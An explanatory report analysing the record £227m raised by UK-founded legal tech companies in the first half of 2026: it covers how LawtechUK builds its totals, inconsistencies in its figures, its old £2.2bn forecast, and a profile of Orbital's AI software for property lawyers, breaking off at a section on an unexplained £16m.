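# The record £227m invested in UK legal tech in the first half of 2026

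## What the £227m figure counts and who produced it

UK legal tech companies raised a record £227m from investors between January and June 2026, 20% more than the £188.8m they raised in the whole of 2025. Both totals come from LawtechUK, a programme that the Ministry of Justice funds to promote the sector. LawtechUK publishes a half-yearly report on the money raised, the Investment Snapshot. *UK legal tech investment on track to exceed £400m in 2026* (Hilborne, 2026), on the legal news site Legal Futures, reports the new findings, and The Global Legal Post's *Number of UK-founded legaltech businesses jumped by 17% in 2025* (2026) gives the 2025 total.

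Legal tech, also called lawtech, is technology that supports, speeds up or replaces parts of legal work. Examples in the Ministry of Justice's *MOJ Lawtech Grant Competition Phase III* include AI tools that help people understand their rights, software that automates routine legal processes, and online platforms for settling disputes. An earlier LawtechUK definition, quoted in the Law Gazette, also included contract management, compliance, electronic signatures and the systems law firms use to run their practices. In LawtechUK's first detailed analysis of the sector, 68% of companies sold mainly to businesses and 7% mainly to consumers.

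### Investment, revenue and law firms' spending

A company "raises" money when investors pay for a share of it, usually by buying new shares. Each raise is called a funding round. The first sizeable round is the seed round, which typically pays for building a product and finding early customers, though some companies raise a smaller "pre-seed" round first. Series A normally follows once the product has some customers, and Series B pays for expanding a product that already sells. Investors call the rounds after Series B, and sometimes Series B itself, "later-stage" or "late-stage".

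These round names describe how far along a company is and are a poor guide to how much it raises. Legal Futures' *Investment in UK lawtech hit new record last year* (2026) lists a late-stage round of £3.1m for TrialView, whose software helps lawyers prepare and present cases. In November 2026 Alecto, a new conveyancing firm built around AI, raised £15m in a seed round, almost five times as much (Rose, 2026, *AI-native conveyancing firm raises £15m in seed funding*).

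LawtechUK's total counts the money companies raise from investors, not their revenue from customers. Companies receive an investment once, in exchange for part ownership, and often spend it well before they make a profit, whereas revenue recurs if customers stay. Lawhive, a consumer law business, raised $60m early in 2026, when its revenue was a little over $35m, and only the $60m counts towards the total.

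The £227m also excludes what law firms spend on technology, such as subscriptions to contract-drafting tools or the cost of building their own. PwC's *UK Legal Services Market Report 2025* (2025) predicts that this kind of spending will rise as firms adopt AI. A law firm's money counts only if the firm buys a stake in a legal tech company, as the London firm Kingsley Napley did when it invested in Let's Think, a start-up whose voice-based tool helps senior lawyers talk through difficult decisions.

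### LawtechUK and its funding

The Ministry of Justice launched LawtechUK in 2019 with £2m. Tech Nation, a support network for growing technology companies, ran it first. CodeBase, an Edinburgh start-up incubator, and Legal Geek, which runs a legal tech community, took over on 1 April 2023 with a further £3m, according to FF News' *New Home for LawtechUk Announced to Build on Existing Success*. By February 2026 the programme had received £7.5m of government money. That month the justice secretary, David Lammy, promised another £4.5m, in three yearly payments of £1.5m.

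The Ministry of Justice extended its expiring contract with CodeBase and Legal Geek by seven months, to 31 October 2026, according to its *Millions invested to boost UK's position as a global tech leader*. In July it opened a competition for a grant of up to £3.62m to run the programme from November 2026 to March 2029. CodeBase won the grant, and Rose (2026), in *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI*, reported on 4 December that the ministry had kept CodeBase and dropped Legal Geek. The £3.62m looks like the remainder of Lammy's £4.5m, not an addition to it, because seven months at £1.5m a year comes to about £0.88m, which leaves £3.62m.

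The change of operator could affect the figures. Legal Geek's map of start-ups was one of the sources for LawtechUK's database. The Law Gazette also reported that the ministry told bidders it did not expect them to continue existing activities. CodeBase therefore does not have to keep counting in the same way.

LawtechUK promotes the sector it measures. The first objective of its new grant is to foster the growth of UK lawtech. It offers to introduce investors to the companies in its database, and it timed its October 2025 Snapshot to coincide with an investor event. Ministers use the results. The March 2026 announcement of the £4.5m, for example, cited LawtechUK's total for 2025 as a sign of the sector's strength. The October 2026 Snapshot came out in the month when the ministry was due to tell bidders the outcome.

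There is some evidence that LawtechUK has been careless with figures in a flattering direction. Its text for the October 2025 Snapshot, which survives in Bristol Law Society's *UK lawtech investment surges as government-backed initiative closes the justice gap*, credits companies that had worked with LawtechUK with "nearly half of all funding" in the first half of 2025. The same sentence gives their share as £30.4m, which is 26% of the £116.6m total. (They were nearly half of the companies, 13 out of 27.) LawtechUK also said in an earlier report that the sector was on track for £2.2bn of investment a year by 2026, roughly ten times what it raised in the first half of that year.

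The £227m total deserves more trust than LawtechUK's commentary on it, because a funding total is harder to inflate than a forecast. Three companies account for more than two-thirds of the money, and companies usually announce their large rounds and name the investors, so an outsider can check most of it.

### How LawtechUK builds the total

The Snapshots draw on the Ecosystem Tracker, a database of legal tech companies that LawtechUK opened to the public in late 2023. According to Solicitors Journal's *LawtechUK Launches Lawtech Ecosystem Tracker Featuring 350+ Companies*, LawtechUK built it using lists of companies from Crunchbase and Beauhurst (two commercial databases of private companies), Mari Sako of Oxford's Saïd Business School, and Legal Geek's Startup Map. Companies can also apply through LawtechUK's website, and staff review applications and updates from the data sources every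 quarter.

LawtechUK then removes companies based on what they do, whether they operate in the UK, whether the venture is specific to law, whether another company has acquired them, and what type of business they are (LawtechUK, 2023). It excludes consultancies. The method statement sets no thresholds, so borderline cases require judgement. These cases matter more now that some technology companies practise law themselves. Lawhive owns a regulated law firm and counts as legal tech. Alecto is itself a law firm, so LawtechUK will face the same problem in classifying its £15m investment in the figures for the second half of 2026.

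Next, staff sort the remaining companies using the Oxford Venture Ecosystem Taxonomy and record details such as region, founding year, size, customer type and investment raised.

For the Snapshot, LawtechUK keeps only companies founded in the UK, whereas the Tracker also covers foreign companies active there. At the end of 2024 the Tracker held 376 companies, of which 270 were founded in the UK, according to Legal Futures' *Investment in UK lawtech hit £140m last year* (2025). The filter therefore excluded 106 companies, or 28%. By the end of 2025 the number of UK-founded companies had grown to 315.

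A company counts as "UK-founded" if it started in the UK, even if its head office is now elsewhere or it will spend the money abroad. All of the $60m that Lawhive raised to speed up its expansion in the United States therefore counts as investment in UK legal tech. Beauhurst's *Top 100 Lawtech Companies in the UK* (2026) instead includes companies with headquarters in the UK that the official register, Companies House, lists as active. A company that began in London and moved its head office to New York would stay in LawtechUK's count but drop out of Beauhurst's.

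Finally, LawtechUK adds up what these companies raised in the six months. It reports acquisitions separately. Legal Futures' *Legal tech investment hits record level in 2025* (2025), for example, lists the eight acquisitions from the first half of 2025 apart from the investment total.

LawtechUK gives out the October 2026 Snapshot through an online request form. Its public method statement dates from December 2023, almost two years before the first Snapshot, and explains how companies get into the database but not how their funding rounds become a total. Several rules therefore remain unpublished:

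- What happens when a company does not disclose how much it raised. Szaniszlo (2026), in *Investment in UK legal tech soars to record high, report finds*, describes regional shares of "total disclosed investment value" in the previous Snapshot, which suggests that undisclosed sums add nothing. If so, the £227m is a minimum.
- Which exchange rate applies to rounds in dollars. This cannot matter much. Legal Futures converted Lawhive's $60m to £44m; at the rate that Law360's *Funding For Legal Tech Sector On Track To Top £400M In 2026* used in October, it comes to about £45m.
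- Whether a round belongs to the date when the company announced it or the date when the money arrived, and whether loans count. A large round announced in early January or late June could land in either half-year.
- When and why LawtechUK revises earlier figures. The two halves of 2025, as first published, add up to about £159m and not £188.8m.

### Seventeen companies and a misleading average

Compared with the first half of 2025, the number of companies that raised money fell from 27 to 17, while the average amount raised per company rose from £4.3m to £13.4m (£227m ÷ 17). LawtechUK calls this the average deal size, but a company that raised two rounds in the period would count as one larger deal.

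Orbital, Lawhive and Wordsmith AI raised most of the £227m. Orbital makes software for property lawyers, and Wordsmith AI sells to companies' in-house legal teams.

| Companies | Money raised | Average per company |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | £227m | £13.4m |
| Orbital, Lawhive and Wordsmith AI | about £156m | about £52m |
| The other 14 | about £71m | about £5.1m |

The £13.4m is a mean, and a few very large values pull a mean upwards. The median, which is the amount raised by the middle company when all are ranked by amount, is a better guide to a typical company. LawtechUK's published results do not include the median, but they do limit how high it could be. With 17 companies, the median is the amount raised by the ninth largest. If Orbital, Lawhive and Wordsmith AI are the top three, the companies ranked fourth to ninth raised at most £71m between them. Each of those six raised at least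 the median, so the median is at most £11.8m. It would be that high only if the bottom eight had raised almost nothing, and it is probably far closer to £5m.

The second half of 2025 shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Twenty companies raised £42m, an average of £2.1m each, but £17.8m of that went to the Scottish company Encompass. The other 19 averaged under £1.3m.

The typical legal tech company probably raised more in early 2026 than a year before, but not three times as much. The average tripled largely because of three companies. The other 14 raised an average of £5.1m, compared with £4.3m for all 27 companies in the first half of 2025. This comparison slightly understates the growth, since the £4.3m includes the previous year's biggest rounds.

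LawtechUK also reports that later-stage rounds brought in more than £160m, about 70% of the total. This figure may largely reflect the same three big rounds. Lawhive's was a Series B, and if LawtechUK counted all three as later-stage, they account for nearly all of that £160m.

Most of the other breakdowns in the Snapshot are just as sensitive to single deals. Consumer-focused companies took 28% of the money, up from 20% in 2025 and 8% in 2024. Lawhive alone would account for over two-thirds of that 28%, which is about £64m. Conveyancing (the legal work of transferring property) and real estate brought in more than £60m, up from £12m in 2024, while the share going to documents and contracts fell to 47% from 67% in 2024. London companies received 59%, Scottish ones 23% and those in the North-West 17%, leaving 1% for Wales, Northern Ireland and the rest of England. Scotland's share was 2.7%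 in 2024. Because the count includes so few companies, one large round can sharply raise a region's share in six months, and the share can fall just as quickly without another.

Companies with female founders raised £3.8m, under 2% of the total. They had raised £13.3m in 2025.

### Is the market maturing?

LawtechUK's explanation is that UK lawtech, for the first time, shows "many of the hallmarks of a mature technology market". It pointed to larger rounds, more follow-on investment (existing companies raising again), regional specialisation and investors' confidence in the leading companies. Christina Blacklaws, who chairs LawtechUK's advisory panel, likewise spoke of stronger "scale-ups" (fast-growing companies past the start-up stage). On this view, the fall from 27 companies to 17 is a healthy sign because investors have become choosier and are backing proven businesses.

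But LawtechUK had already made very similar claims about quite different figures. In October 2025, with 27 companies raising an average of £4.3m, it announced "a new phase of maturity". The next Snapshot described the sector's "growing depth and maturity" after a half-year in which the average was £2.1m. If many small rounds and a few huge ones both show maturity, investors can't learn much from the word.

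The same pattern appears across UK technology. *UK tech funding nearly doubles to $15.3bn* (Young, 2026) reports that funding for all UK technology companies nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to $15.3bn, and went to fewer companies. Legal tech's total also nearly doubled from the first half of 2025. Something specific to legal tech may have contributed, but a general shift among investors towards fewer, larger investments would produce the same result on its own.

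Beauhurst, one of the Tracker's data sources, reaches the opposite conclusion, describing the sector as "an emerging sector at an inflection point rather than a mature one consolidating". Of the 100 UK legal tech companies that have raised the most, it puts 34 at the seed stage, 33 at the next stage, venture, and only two in its "established" category.

Follow-on investment is the better evidence for LawtechUK's view. Lawhive raised its Series B little more than a year after a $40m Series A, and by that stage investors can examine a company's sales as well as its plan. But this is evidence about individual companies, and about 95% of the 315 UK-founded legal tech companies that existed at the end of 2025 raised nothing that LawtechUK counted in the next six months.

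## How the total compares with earlier years

The £227m is the highest of the three half-year totals LawtechUK has published. Its Investment Snapshots began with the first half of 2025. LawtechUK's announcements also include a total for 2024 and a growth rate that implies one for 2023. They include no totals for 2021 or 2022, when investors may have put in more, so calling £227m a record is safe only for the period since the start of 2023.

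### Five counts of UK legal tech investment

Other organisations have counted the same kind of investment, each choosing which companies to include. Thomson Reuters' *Investment in UK's Legaltech Sector More than Doubled to £61m in 2018* (2019) covers 34 of the fastest-growing start-ups. The company, which supplies information and software to lawyers, tracked them with Legal Geek.

Two larger counts followed in 2021. For LawtechUK's *Shaping the Future of Law* (2021), the consultancy Frontier Economics estimated investment in just under 200 companies. Sako and Parnham's *Technology and Innovation in Legal Services* (2021) identified 104 start-ups using two directories, Crunchbase and Legal Technology Hub. They did the work at Oxford for the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. The recent figures come from Beauhurst and LawtechUK's Tracker.

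| Who counted | Which companies | Totals |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters and Legal Geek | 34 fast-growing UK start-ups with reliable investment data | Under £1.5m in 2014; £22m in 2017; £61m in 2018; £62m in the first nine months of 2019 |
| LawtechUK with Frontier Economics | Just under 200 UK companies, including some in legal compliance | £24m in 2017; £674m in all |
| Sako and Parnham | 104 UK start-ups founded in or after 2008 | Under $200m in every year except 2021; $853m in all |
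| LawtechUK's Tracker and Snapshots | UK-founded companies | About £127m in 2023; £139.6m in 2024; £188.8m in 2025 |
| Beauhurst | Active companies with UK headquarters; money from selling shares only | £263m in 2017; £159m in 2024; £301m in 2025 |

The £127m figure for 2023 is calculated from Startups Magazine's *From innovation to investment* (2025), which gives £139.6m for 2024, a 10% rise on the year before.

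The Thomson Reuters figures probably exaggerate the growth, because Thomson Reuters and Legal Geek picked companies that were growing fast in 2019 and looked back at what they had raised. Start-ups that raised money in 2014 and then failed would not be on the list, and many of the 34 companies on it were probably too new to have raised much by then. One deal also made up more than half of the latest figure, £62m for nine months. Tessian, whose software protects law firms from data breaches, raised £33.5m in early 2019.

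A year's total can depend heavily on whether one company is counted. For 2017, Thomson Reuters puts investment at £22m, LawtechUK at £24m and Beauhurst at £263m. Most of the difference comes from RWS Group, a language and intellectual property services company that has raised £225m and that Beauhurst treats as legal tech. Without RWS, Beauhurst's 2017 total could be as low as £38m. Beauhurst treats 2017 as a one-off when it calls 2024's £159m a record.

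The comparison with 2025 also depends on definitions. Beauhurst counted £301m from 61 deals that year, while LawtechUK counted £188.8m from 47 companies. LawtechUK's £227m for the first half of 2026 exceeds its own total for 2025 but not Beauhurst's. The comparison with Beauhurst's total mixes two sources, however, and Beauhurst's count for the same six months may well be higher than LawtechUK's. Beauhurst found 22 deals worth £88.5m in the first quarter alone, whereas LawtechUK found 17 companies in the full half-year.

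Even the figures for individual companies differ. In *Legal technology horizon scanning*, Blacklaws (2024) reported that Genie AI, which makes contract software, received £23.45m of investment in 2024. Beauhurst puts the total Genie AI has ever raised at £15.9m. Beauhurst counts only share sales, so a grant or loan could explain part of the difference. But if the Tracker used Blacklaws's figure, LawtechUK may have overstated the 2024 total by several million pounds.

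### The £30.2m gap in the 2025 figures

LawtechUK's total for 2025 is £188.8m, which is £30.2m more than the sum of its two half-year figures. Legal Cheek's *UK lawtech investment surges to record levels* (2025) reports £116.6m for the first half, and the figure for the second half is £42m, which makes £158.6m. The company counts do add up, with 27 in the first half and 20 in the second making the 47 that Legal Futures gives for the year.

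LawtechUK's announcements and the news coverage don't explain the mismatch between the £42m and the £188.8m. The Global Legal Post printed both figures in the same sentence without comment. There are at least three possible explanations.

Databases often record funding rounds months late, so LawtechUK could have found another £30.2m for the first half of 2025. The money would have to have gone to companies it had already counted, because the number of companies did not change. It would also have raised the average for that half from £4.3m to £5.4m, but according to Hilborne, LawtechUK was still using £4.3m in October 2026. The second half cannot account for the money either, since 20 companies at the published average of £2.1m make £42m.

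LawtechUK normally keeps acquisitions separate, and nothing in the published figures suggests that the annual total includes them. It could still include some of the prices buyers paid for the 12 UK legal tech companies they acquired in 2025.

**Double counting.** The £116.6m already includes the £30.4m that Bristol Law Society reported for companies that had worked with LawtechUK. Suppose someone added it again as a separate item:

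£116.6m + £30.4m + £42m = £189.0m

LawtechUK appears to have rounded the £42m. If the exact figure was £41.8m, the sum is £188.8m, which matches the published total.

Double counting is the best of the three explanations, because it accounts for the size of the gap and for the company counts, which it would not have changed. It is still a guess, because one of the several published figures might fit the gap by chance. LawtechUK's later data does not settle the question. Today's Family Lawyer's *Record investment in legal tech and artificial intelligence solutions* reports that companies in LawtechUK's community raised £35.07m in 2025, "around 20%" of the total. That amount is 19% of £188.8m and 22% of £158.6m, so the description could fit either total.

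The choice of total changes the growth rates a good deal:

| Comparison | If 2025 was £188.8m | If 2025 was £158.6m |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 against 2024 | up 35% | up 14% |
| First half of 2026 against all of 2025 | up 20% | up 43% |

If the lower total is right, LawtechUK has overstated the growth in 2025 and understated the growth in 2026. The Ministry of Justice repeated the 35% figure when it announced the programme's extra £4.5m. The years rank in the same order with either total, so the claim that 2026 beat 2025 holds. The first half of 2025 is a safer comparison because it avoids the disputed total, and it gives a rise of 95%.

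The gap also affects how sharp the slowdown in late 2025 appears. According to the published half-year figures, investment fell by 64%, from £116.6m in the first half to £42m in the second. Subtracting the first-half figure from the annual total instead gives £72.2m for the second half, a fall of 38%.

LawtechUK has also changed its breakdown of 2024 investment, though not the total. The October 2026 Snapshot puts the share that went to documents and contracts at 67%, which would be about £94m. In 2025, Startups Magazine gave the same category "almost £20 million", or 14%. LawtechUK may have moved some companies between categories. If 14% is the right figure for 2024, the reported fall from 67% to 47% in 2026 would instead be a steep rise. The figures for the consumer share of 2024 investment differ less, at 8% in the Snapshot and 14% in Startups Magazine.

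### Whether 2021 or 2022 was bigger

LawtechUK has also published running totals of everything the sector has raised, and these suggest that 2021 and 2022 were very large years. By the end of 2024, UK-founded companies set up since 1990 had raised £1.7bn, according to Legal Futures. By the end of 2020 the figure was £674m, as Legal Futures' *Investment in lawtech companies doubles but firms lag behind* reports. Subtraction gives an estimate for the two missing years:

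| | Amount |
|---|---|
| All investment to the end of 2024 | £1,700m |
| Less 2024 | £140m |
| Less 2023 | £127m |
| All investment to the end of 2022 | about £1,430m |
| Less all investment to the end of 2020 | £674m |
| **2021 and 2022 together** | **about £760m** |

That is an average of £380m a year, about twice the "record" total for 2025.

LawtechUK did not count the same companies each time, so the subtraction does not work. Startups Magazine's *The LawtechUK Report Maps the UK's Legal Success Story* gives the running total from the first Tracker report, in early 2024, as at least £1.38bn from 254 companies. A year later the total was £1.7bn from 270 companies. The increase of £320m is about £180m more than companies raised in 2024, so LawtechUK must have added older investments it had previously missed.

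If the £674m figure had similar omissions, part of the £760m belongs to 2020 or earlier. There is a precedent in the £290m total that Tech Nation, which then ran LawtechUK, gave in December 2020 (cited by Sako and Parnham). LawtechUK's report the following year more than doubled that total.

However, the omissions would have to be large. For 2021 and 2022 both to fall below 2025's £188.8m, companies must have raised at least £1.05bn by the end of 2020, over 50% more than the £674m LawtechUK counted. With the older running total of £1.38bn, the minimum falls to about £875m, which is still 30% more than LawtechUK's count.

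Sako and Parnham's count also suggests that investment was high in 2021. They published in July of that year, so their 2021 figure covers only about half the year, yet it was the only year in their count to reach $200m (around £145m at the exchange rate of the time). This is more than the £116.6m that LawtechUK described as a record in 2025, though Sako and Parnham included some loans and grants.

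Beauhurst's figures suggest the opposite. It dates 71% of its £1.42bn all-time total, or about £1.01bn, to the years since the start of 2020. Subtracting 2024, 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 leaves at most £460m for 2020 to 2023, an average of at most £115m a year. But Beauhurst removes companies from its list when they close or move abroad, and it seems to remove the money they raised as well. Totals for past years would therefore shrink over time, making new records easier to set. The Tracker may have a milder form of the same problem, because LawtechUK takes acquired companies into account when it decides what to remove.

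LawtechUK's announcements do not include year-by-year totals, so readers cannot use them to check whether £227m is a record. LawtechUK could settle this, because the Tracker records how much investment each company has raised.

The £227m invested in the first half of 2026 exceeds each of LawtechUK's full-year totals for 2023, 2024 and 2025. It also exceeds the total for 2020, which was about £195m if investment grew from £24m in 2017 at LawtechUK's stated average of 101% a year. Only the four half-years in 2021 and 2022 could have been higher. If those two years brought in £760m, the average half-year was £190m, and one strong half could easily have passed £227m. On LawtechUK's definition, 2021 or 2022 probably beat every full year from 2023 to 2025. There is a roughly even chance that one of them included a better half-year than the first half of 2026.

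### The forecast of £2.2bn a year by 2026

Companies would have to raise almost £2bn in the second half of 2026 to reach the £2.2bn that LawtechUK forecast for the year. The Law Society Gazette reported the forecast in early 2024, when LawtechUK launched the first Tracker report.

The number was already three years old. It comes from Frontier Economics' work for *Shaping the Future of Law* and, like the £227m, covers private investment in legal tech companies. The same report includes a separate estimate that demand for legal tech could be worth £22bn a year to the economy. Frontier Economics used a new dataset of legal tech companies, data on other young technology sectors and desk research, according to LawtechUK's *Report Highlights Opportunity Of UK Lawtech And Calls For Collaboration*.

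LawtechUK said in 2021 that legal tech investment "could reach" £1.6bn to £2.2bn. It projected investment at growth rates between 10% and 50% a year, and the 50% rate gave the £2.2bn figure. It compared that figure with what financial technology had attracted in 2018.

The report does not state the starting point, but the £195m estimate for 2020 reproduces the top figure almost exactly:

| Growth each year from 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |
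|---|---|---|
| 10% | £314m | £345m |
| 30% | £724m | £941m |
| 50% | £1.48bn | £2.22bn |
| LawtechUK's later count | £188.8m | £227m (first half only) |

LawtechUK linked the lower end of its published range, £1.6bn, to a middle scenario of 30% annual growth. But growth at that rate from £195m gives only £941m, and reaching £1.6bn would take about 42% a year. If the 30% is correct, even the lower end of the range was much too high.

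Investment in 2025 fell well short of the slowest scenario. On LawtechUK's own figures, the total for that "record" year was slightly below the estimate for 2020. The two counts do not cover exactly the same companies. Frontier Economics included technology for legal compliance, the fastest-growing part of its sample, and the Tracker may exclude some of those companies. That could explain a modest shortfall, but hardly the gap of more than £1.2bn between actual investment and the 50% scenario.

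The high growth rates came from a short and unusual period. Investment roughly doubled each year between 2017 and 2020, but it started from only £24m, when insurance technology, the next smallest sector in the comparison, attracted £98m. A few large rounds can double a total that small, far fewer than it takes to double £195m.

By early 2024, LawtechUK had reason to drop the forecast. Companies had raised about £127m in 2023, so investment would have had to grow by about 159% a year for three years to reach £2.2bn, but it grew by 10% in 2024.

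The forecast may have remained credible partly because people mistook the running total for a yearly figure. In December 2024 Blacklaws wrote that UK legal tech had received £1.38bn in 2023, but that was the Tracker's total for all years, nearly 11 times what companies had raised in 2023 alone. If companies had raised £1.38bn in 2023, reaching £2.2bn by 2026 would have required growth of only 17% a year.

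## Orbital: software for property lawyers

Orbital, a London company that makes AI software for property lawyers, raised $60m (about £44m) in a Series B that it announced on 26 January 2026. Brighton Park Capital, a New York growth fund, led the round and took a seat on the board, according to Brighton Park Capital's *Orbital raises $60M Series B to automate real estate law with AI* (2026).

The new investors included Grosvenor Group, a property company that was already a customer, and REV, the venture capital arm of RELX. RELX owns the legal publisher LexisNexis and was soon among the companies hit by the launch of Anthropic's legal plug-in. The LegalTech Fund and Moderne Ventures also joined. Earlier backers, including Outward, Seedcamp and the venture arm of the property services company JLL, invested again. Several of these investors work in law or property, so they should be better than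 most at judging the product, but as investors they also have a reason to praise it.

Will Pearce and Ed Boulle founded the company in 2018 as Orbital Witness. BeBeez (2026) puts the company's 2020 seed round at €3.64m. Estate Agent Today's *AI property due diligence platform to enter residential market* reports that the venture arm of the US title insurer First American led a £7.5m Series A in 2023. The Series B took total funding to $75m and raised four times as much as all of Orbital's earlier rounds combined.

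Orbital plans to use the money to double its headcount, open more US offices and build a single workspace for property lawyers. It had roughly 80 employees when its chief technology officer, Andrew Thompson, gave the talk *Buy Now, Maybe Pay Later* (2025). In the company's announcement, *We've Raised $60M to Automate Real Estate Law With AI*, Thompson (2026) names Chicago and Austin as possible office sites. The product and engineering teams will keep growing in London while the commercial side expands in America, so a good part of this UK investment will probably pay American salaries. The United States was already Orbital's biggest market by April, Thompson said on The Geek in Review podcast, in the episode *Orbital CTO Andrew Thompson on Practice Area AI* (2026).

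### One purchase, from title to registration

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy a small office building in England with one tenant. The lease dates from June 2008, and a deed of variation from March 2016 changed the rent. Before the fund commits, its lawyer has to find out what the fund would own and what might cost it money later.

In *Would You Trust an Agent to Buy Your House?*, Orbital engineer Morley (2026) goes through the stages of a house purchase and the tools for each. Morley describes systems that Orbital has "actually built or are actively building", so some may not be on sale yet.

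The lawyer starts with the title documents, which in England and Wales come from HM Land Registry. Its register lists the owner, any charges (debts secured on the property) and any restrictions on selling it. Orbital's software can order the documents from online portals and flag the charges and restrictions. The lawyer then decides whether a restriction would block the sale and what the seller must do about it.

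The lawyer next reads the lease with every later document that changed it, and writes a lease report covering matters such as the rent, repairs and the tenant's rights to leave. Here the rent depends on two documents, and a lawyer who reads only the lease will give the buyer the 2008 figure. *We built an AI Assistant, Orbital Copilot* (Thompson, 2024) demonstrates the software using a lease and deed with these dates. The software searches both documents and works out how the deed changes the lease.

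Buyers of large property portfolios may have hundreds of leases to review. According to *AI innovation drives welcome change* (2024), by the law firm Clifford Chance, the firm groups similar leases, gets a full report from Orbital on one "base" lease in each group, and uses other software to find where the other leases differ from it.

The lawyer also orders searches, which are reports from the local authority, the water company and commercial data providers. Those in emapsite's *Commercial Searches* cover risks and issues including contaminated land, flooding, mining and planning. The seller answers a long list of written questions. Orbital's software can order searches and summarise the results, but the client has to decide, with the lawyer's advice, whether a flood risk is acceptable at the price.

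The software edits the contract using AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task and carry it out with tools. Several agents edit different sections of the Word file at the same time, then a "parent" agent merges the edits and checks that the sections agree. The software also drafts the report to the client, which sets out the risks.

After that, the two sides exchange contracts, the buyer pays, and the lawyer registers the new owner. Morley describes no tool for payment or registration, and expects a qualified person to stay involved "for the foreseeable".

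### How the software writes a lease report

Thompson's 2025 talk shows the process with a lease of about 70 pages and a deed of about 30:

1. The lawyer chooses a type of report and uploads the documents.
2. Text recognition software converts the typing and handwriting into text.
3. An agent plans the report and splits it into small tasks, such as finding the date of the lease or the current rent.
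4. For each task, the software sends several requests to a language model and records the answer with the passage that supports it.
5. The lawyer checks the answers, clicking on a citation to see the highlighted passage in the original, and downloads the report as a Word file.

Orbital uses language models trained by other companies. By mid-2025 it had moved from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 through to GPT-4.1, and had also used several of OpenAI's "reasoning" models. Orbital supplies the tools around the model, the property data and well over 1,000 sets of legal instructions, many written by former property lawyers. Thompson wrote in 2024 that it also draws on HM Land Registry data and legal reference material.

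The citations make wrong answers easy to catch. If the report gives the wrong rent, the lawyer can open the cited clause and see the mistake in seconds. Omissions are much harder to catch. If the software misses a break clause, which lets the tenant leave early, there is no citation to click. The lawyer will notice only by reading the lease, which uses up the time the software was meant to save. The time saved therefore depends on how far lawyers trust the software to have found everything.

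### Maps and boundaries

Property work also involves plans and surveys, which give Orbital its best argument against general-purpose AI models. On a podcast, Thompson gave the example of a boundary described in writing as running to the tree on the corner, continuing for 20 paces and turning 30 degrees. The software has to extract that description, convert it into points, lines and curves, and draw them on a map. An agent can then add easements (rights over someone else's land, such as a right of way), take a screenshot and analyse the result.

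In April 2026 Thompson said that AI models for images still failed on complex surveys. Orbital therefore combined them with text recognition and older machine-learning methods, using the methods to check each other. Thompson said the models failed because detailed surveys are mostly in private documents, so AI companies have few to train on. But Thompson expected image models to catch up eventually, as language models did with text, and Orbital would then lose part of this advantage.

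Surveys matter most in the United States, where lawyers compare them with a "title commitment", a title insurer's offer of cover that can list hundreds of exceptions. In November 2026 Orbital became the first AI platform licensed to use the American Land Title Association's policy forms and survey standards (ALTA, 2026). Russo (2026) reports in *American Land Title Association Taps Orbital as Content Platform* that commercial property lawyers can now use the forms inside Orbital's software. Rivals can write their own legal instructions fairly easily, but they need the association's permission to use its official text.

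### Customers and time savings

Orbital's customers include hundreds of law firms. The company says more than 5,000 property professionals use its software, which supports 200,000 residential and commercial transactions a year, or about 40 per user. It does not define "supporting" a transaction, which could mean anything from one title check to most of the legal work.

Legaltech Hub's directory entry *Orbital* lists 13 law firms as customers, including Clifford Chance, Freshfields, and Slaughter and May. At least three of the 13 (Clifford Chance, BCLP and Charles Russell Speechlys) were among Orbital's first paying customers in January 2024.

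Thompson said in 2025 that annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions, had grown from zero to "multiple seven figures" in the roughly 18 months after the company's AI assistant, Orbital Copilot, went on sale. If that figure was in dollars, the $60m round was more than six times Orbital's annual recurring revenue in mid-2025. Neither the company's announcements nor its customers' accounts include a price for the software.

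Orbital and its customers have published several estimates of the time saved:

| Source | Task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson, 2024 | Lease report taking 2 to 10 hours or more | Up to 70% |
| Macfarlanes, a London law firm | Lease review | About 45 minutes to an hour |
| A residential conveyancing customer | Title check taking 2 to 3 hours | About an hour |
| Orbital's website | Checking property documents | 50% |

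The Macfarlanes figure comes from Orbital's own case study, *Macfarlanes scales real estate due diligence with Orbital*, and the residential one from a promotional page on Today's Conveyancer. Even these figures are well below the headline claim. A 70% saving would cut 84 minutes from a two-hour lease report and seven hours from a ten-hour one. The residential customer saved between a third and a half. BCLP, which tested the software and helped develop its lease reports, wrote only that manual work had been "significantly reduced".

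A saving of about an hour per document seems believable, and it is worth a lot to a firm with hundreds of leases to review. A firm that charges a fixed fee keeps the benefit, but one that bills by the hour loses an hour's fees unless it finds other work or raises its rates. Thompson says fixed fees are common in UK property work and hourly billing is more common in the United States, where Orbital is now expanding. American firms may therefore have less financial reason to buy software just to save time.

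### What is known about accuracy

Orbital gives no error rate in its public claims about accuracy, and there appears to be no published independent test. In 2025 Thompson described the company's approach as "vibes over evals". Before a release, people who knew property law tried the software, judged the results and sometimes noted problems in a spreadsheet. The company still planned to create a systematic set of tests.

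Thompson's main defence is speed. When a customer reports a mistake, one of Orbital's lawyers can change the instructions, often within minutes or hours, and every other customer gets the correction. In an interview published by Outward, one of Orbital's investors, Thompson said that retraining a model could take a month (Sirůčková and Dhote, 2026, *In conversation with Orbital CTO Andrew Thompson*).

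Quick repairs help only once somebody has noticed the mistake. The buyer might not discover a missed break clause until the tenant leaves, years after the purchase. Large law firms have kept using Orbital, which is evidence that they find it useful when a lawyer checks the results, but much weaker evidence that the software rarely misses anything.

Thompson accepts that someone has to be liable when AI makes a mistake in legal work, and told Sirůčková and Dhote that AI would need something like lawyers' insurance before people could trust it as much as they trust lawyers. Orbital says on its website that it is "comprehensively insured as a business", but this does not show that its policy would pay a buyer who relied on a faulty report. For now, the client's obvious claim is against the law firm.

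### Most of a category's growth

LawtechUK called conveyancing and real estate "a major investment destination" after the category raised more than £60m in the half-year. Orbital raised £44m of that, almost three-quarters, and the other companies raised about £16m. Even without Orbital, the category would have raised more in six months than the £12m it raised in all of 2024, but the increase would be much smaller than the headline figures imply. Alecto's £15m seed round in November could give the category another large deal in the second half.

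Even the £16m may be too high, because LawtechUK's figures for its three biggest companies do not match the rounds they announced.

### The unexplained £16m

LawtechUK says Orbital, Lawhive and Wordsmith AI raised about £156m between them, as Hilborne reports. The press reported their rounds as £44m, £44m and £52m, which total £140m.

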